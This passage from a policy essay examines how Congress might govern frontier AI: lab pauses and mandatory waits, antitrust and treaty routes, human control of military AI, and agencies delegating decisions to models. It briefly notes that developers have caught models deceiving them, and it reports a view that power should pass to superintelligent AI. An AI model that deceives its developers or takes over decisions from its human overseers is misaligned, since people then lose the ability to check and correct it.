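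The letter's explanation is that no company or country wants to slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. A lab can withstand a short pause after an accident, but it would lose customers and staff during a long one.

The labs disagree about how much AI is speeding them up. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In an interview published on November 29 and covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. After its work inside Anthropic, METR estimated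 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own research.

Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64 percent as long, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. If the rest of the time goes to waiting for chips to run experiments, faster coding can't shorten that wait. But a lab has reasons to describe its progress differently to investors and regulators, so Congress would need measurements that the lab did not choose.

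### Would a mandatory wait help?

Under Amodei's plan, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The value of the wait depends on whether research is accelerating.

Suppose a lab takes 120 days to build each model, so it builds three in a year. If it has to wait 75 days after each one and does nothing useful in that time, it builds two. Now suppose each model cuts the time needed to build the next by 30 percent. The lab then builds six models in a year without the wait, but still only two with it. The same wait loses the lab one model when progress is steady and four when it is speeding up, which is when people would most want time to check a model. The real effect would be smaller, because the lab could keep working with its older model during the wait.

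A wait is also easy to enforce, because it only requires checking dates, and it applies to every lab, so no company falls behind its competitors by being careful. But a lab could avoid it by training a series of slightly stronger models, none of which counts as "much stronger" than the last. To prevent this, Congress would have to compare each model with the one the lab was using when its last wait ended.

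Foreign competition is a more serious objection. In December, the best public American model led Kimi K3.1 Pro by about 90 days, the length of one wait. Two such waits could put a Chinese lab in front if it kept up its present pace. But that pace might slow too. The House chairs conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the outputs of American models, and slower American progress would leave less to copy. Still, nobody knows how much of the American lead would remain, and adopting a long series of waits would be reckless without an agreement that also bound China.

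### Who could authorize a pause?

A lab can pause its own work at any time, but labs that agreed to pause could be sued under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for an agreement among engineers not to compete on price. The Defense Production Act protects some voluntary agreements that a president sponsors for national defense, but no court has decided whether this protection would cover an agreement to do less research.

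A binding national pause on AI research would almost certainly need a statute. A president has no clear power to order one, because the export and emergency statutes depend on a foreign connection and the Defense Production Act is mainly about obtaining supplies. A judge hearing one of the November lawsuits could order the companies in that case to stop, but could not make policy for the whole industry.

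An international pause could begin as a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present but no vote in the House. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could block it. A president could instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by joint resolution, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for an interim limit on nuclear missiles. That takes only a majority in each house, though a filibuster can raise the Senate threshold to 60 votes.

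A president could also sign an agreement alone, but it would not give him new power over private labs. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president cannot by himself make a treaty enforceable as domestic law when the treaty's own terms do not. Arms control law also requires a treaty or a statute before the United States commits to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, though lawyers could argue about whether a limit on frontier models would count.

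Any serious AI treaty would need inspections, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed a separate law the next year on inspections of private chemical plants. An AI treaty would probably need a similar law for data centers, which would give the House a say even though it doesn't vote on treaties.

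Congress could decide in advance what level of automated AI research should require a lab to wait, and who measures it. Voting every time a lab wants to use a better model internally would make little sense, because models improve continually and members would need access to secrets valuable to rivals. Without a law, the labs will continue to make that decision themselves, under competitive pressure that their own employees say no lab can resist alone.

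### Handing public decisions to AI

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the limits of military AI in a contract dispute. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist similar pressure.

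Whatever the merits of Anthropic's terms, neither a supplier nor the department that wants the weapons is well placed to decide how a country fights. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, but Congress has used it sparingly. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary can change it. The defense act for 2025 went a little further for nuclear weapons, declaring it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use them.

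The argument broadened on November 25, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported that Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

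Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a car but doesn't hold inside a government. Deciding one disability claim is a task, but an AI system that decides two million of them in practice settles what "disabled" means, even if no official ever chose to let it govern. A legislature that waited for a formal transfer of power before acting would probably never see one.

Governments have written down even less about military decisions. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement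 released after the talks.

The missing text matters because "involved" could describe an officer who chooses each target or one who only switches the system on. In 2024 the White House did state in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was a political commitment that a later president could drop. Congress could make the American side of such a commitment binding by statute, although a president might object that a detailed rule interfered with his authority as commander in chief.

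### May an agency let a model use its power?

Officials often pass some of the power Congress gives them to someone else, which lawyers call subdelegation. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2004. The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide when telephone companies must share parts of their networks. The court struck this down. It presumed that an agency may subdelegate to its own staff unless Congress indicates otherwise, but may subdelegate to outsiders only if Congress has authorized it. Outsiders may still collect facts and give advice.

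An AI model doesn't fit well as either agency staff or an outsider. It works inside the agency like an employee, but nobody can discipline it or question it under oath, and a private company trains it and may change it in the next update. The court worried that outsiders make it less clear who is accountable and may pursue their own aims, and both worries apply to a model.

The law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lehr took a more relaxed view in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), comparing machine learning to a measuring instrument. They argued that officials have to specify an algorithm's goal and that the algorithm has no competing interests. That is a fair description of software that predicts which restaurants need an inspection, but it fits frontier models less well, because developers can't specify their goals as precisely and have caught models deceiving them.

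The Constitution may also prevent even Congress from giving a model final authority over a significant decision, because nobody can appoint a model to an office. Under *Lucia v. SEC*, a 2018 Supreme Court case, people who hold a continuing position and exercise significant federal authority are officers, whom the president, a court or a department head must appoint.

Suppose Congress lets the commerce secretary block any AI model that poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe, and the secretary uses an AI system to help.

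- If the system summarizes test results and the secretary decides, the arrangement is lawful. It is advice.
- If the system issues orders by itself, a court would probably strike them down, because the statute gives the judgment about "significant" risk to the secretary.
- If the system recommends orders and an authorized official signs them all, the orders would probably survive, provided the written reasons were sound.

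The last arrangement is the most worrying because it can be legal even if nobody exercises any judgment. An official who signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Courts rarely examine how carefully an official considered a decision, following a rule the Supreme Court laid down in 1941. A legislature that wants human judgment must therefore require it, for example by capping how many cases one official may sign or by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer.

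Other legislatures have already set rules for automated government decisions. German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion to exercise. An authority could therefore be allowed to automate the calculation of a fixed fee, but not the assessment of whether a business is reliable enough for a license. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. This at least makes the transfer of decision-making explicit, but it makes the minister answerable for decisions that perhaps nobody in the department has considered.

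Requiring a new statute for every use of AI would be excessive, because agencies have used software for decades and a person whose claim has waited two years may prefer a quick answer from a machine. The German rule is a better approach. An agency can automate arithmetic and record-keeping on its own authority, but it should need express permission from the legislature before it uses a model to make discretionary decisions about someone's rights. Congress can also forbid an official to delegate a particular power, as it did when it required the health secretary to decide personally whether to suspend a drug as an imminent hazard.
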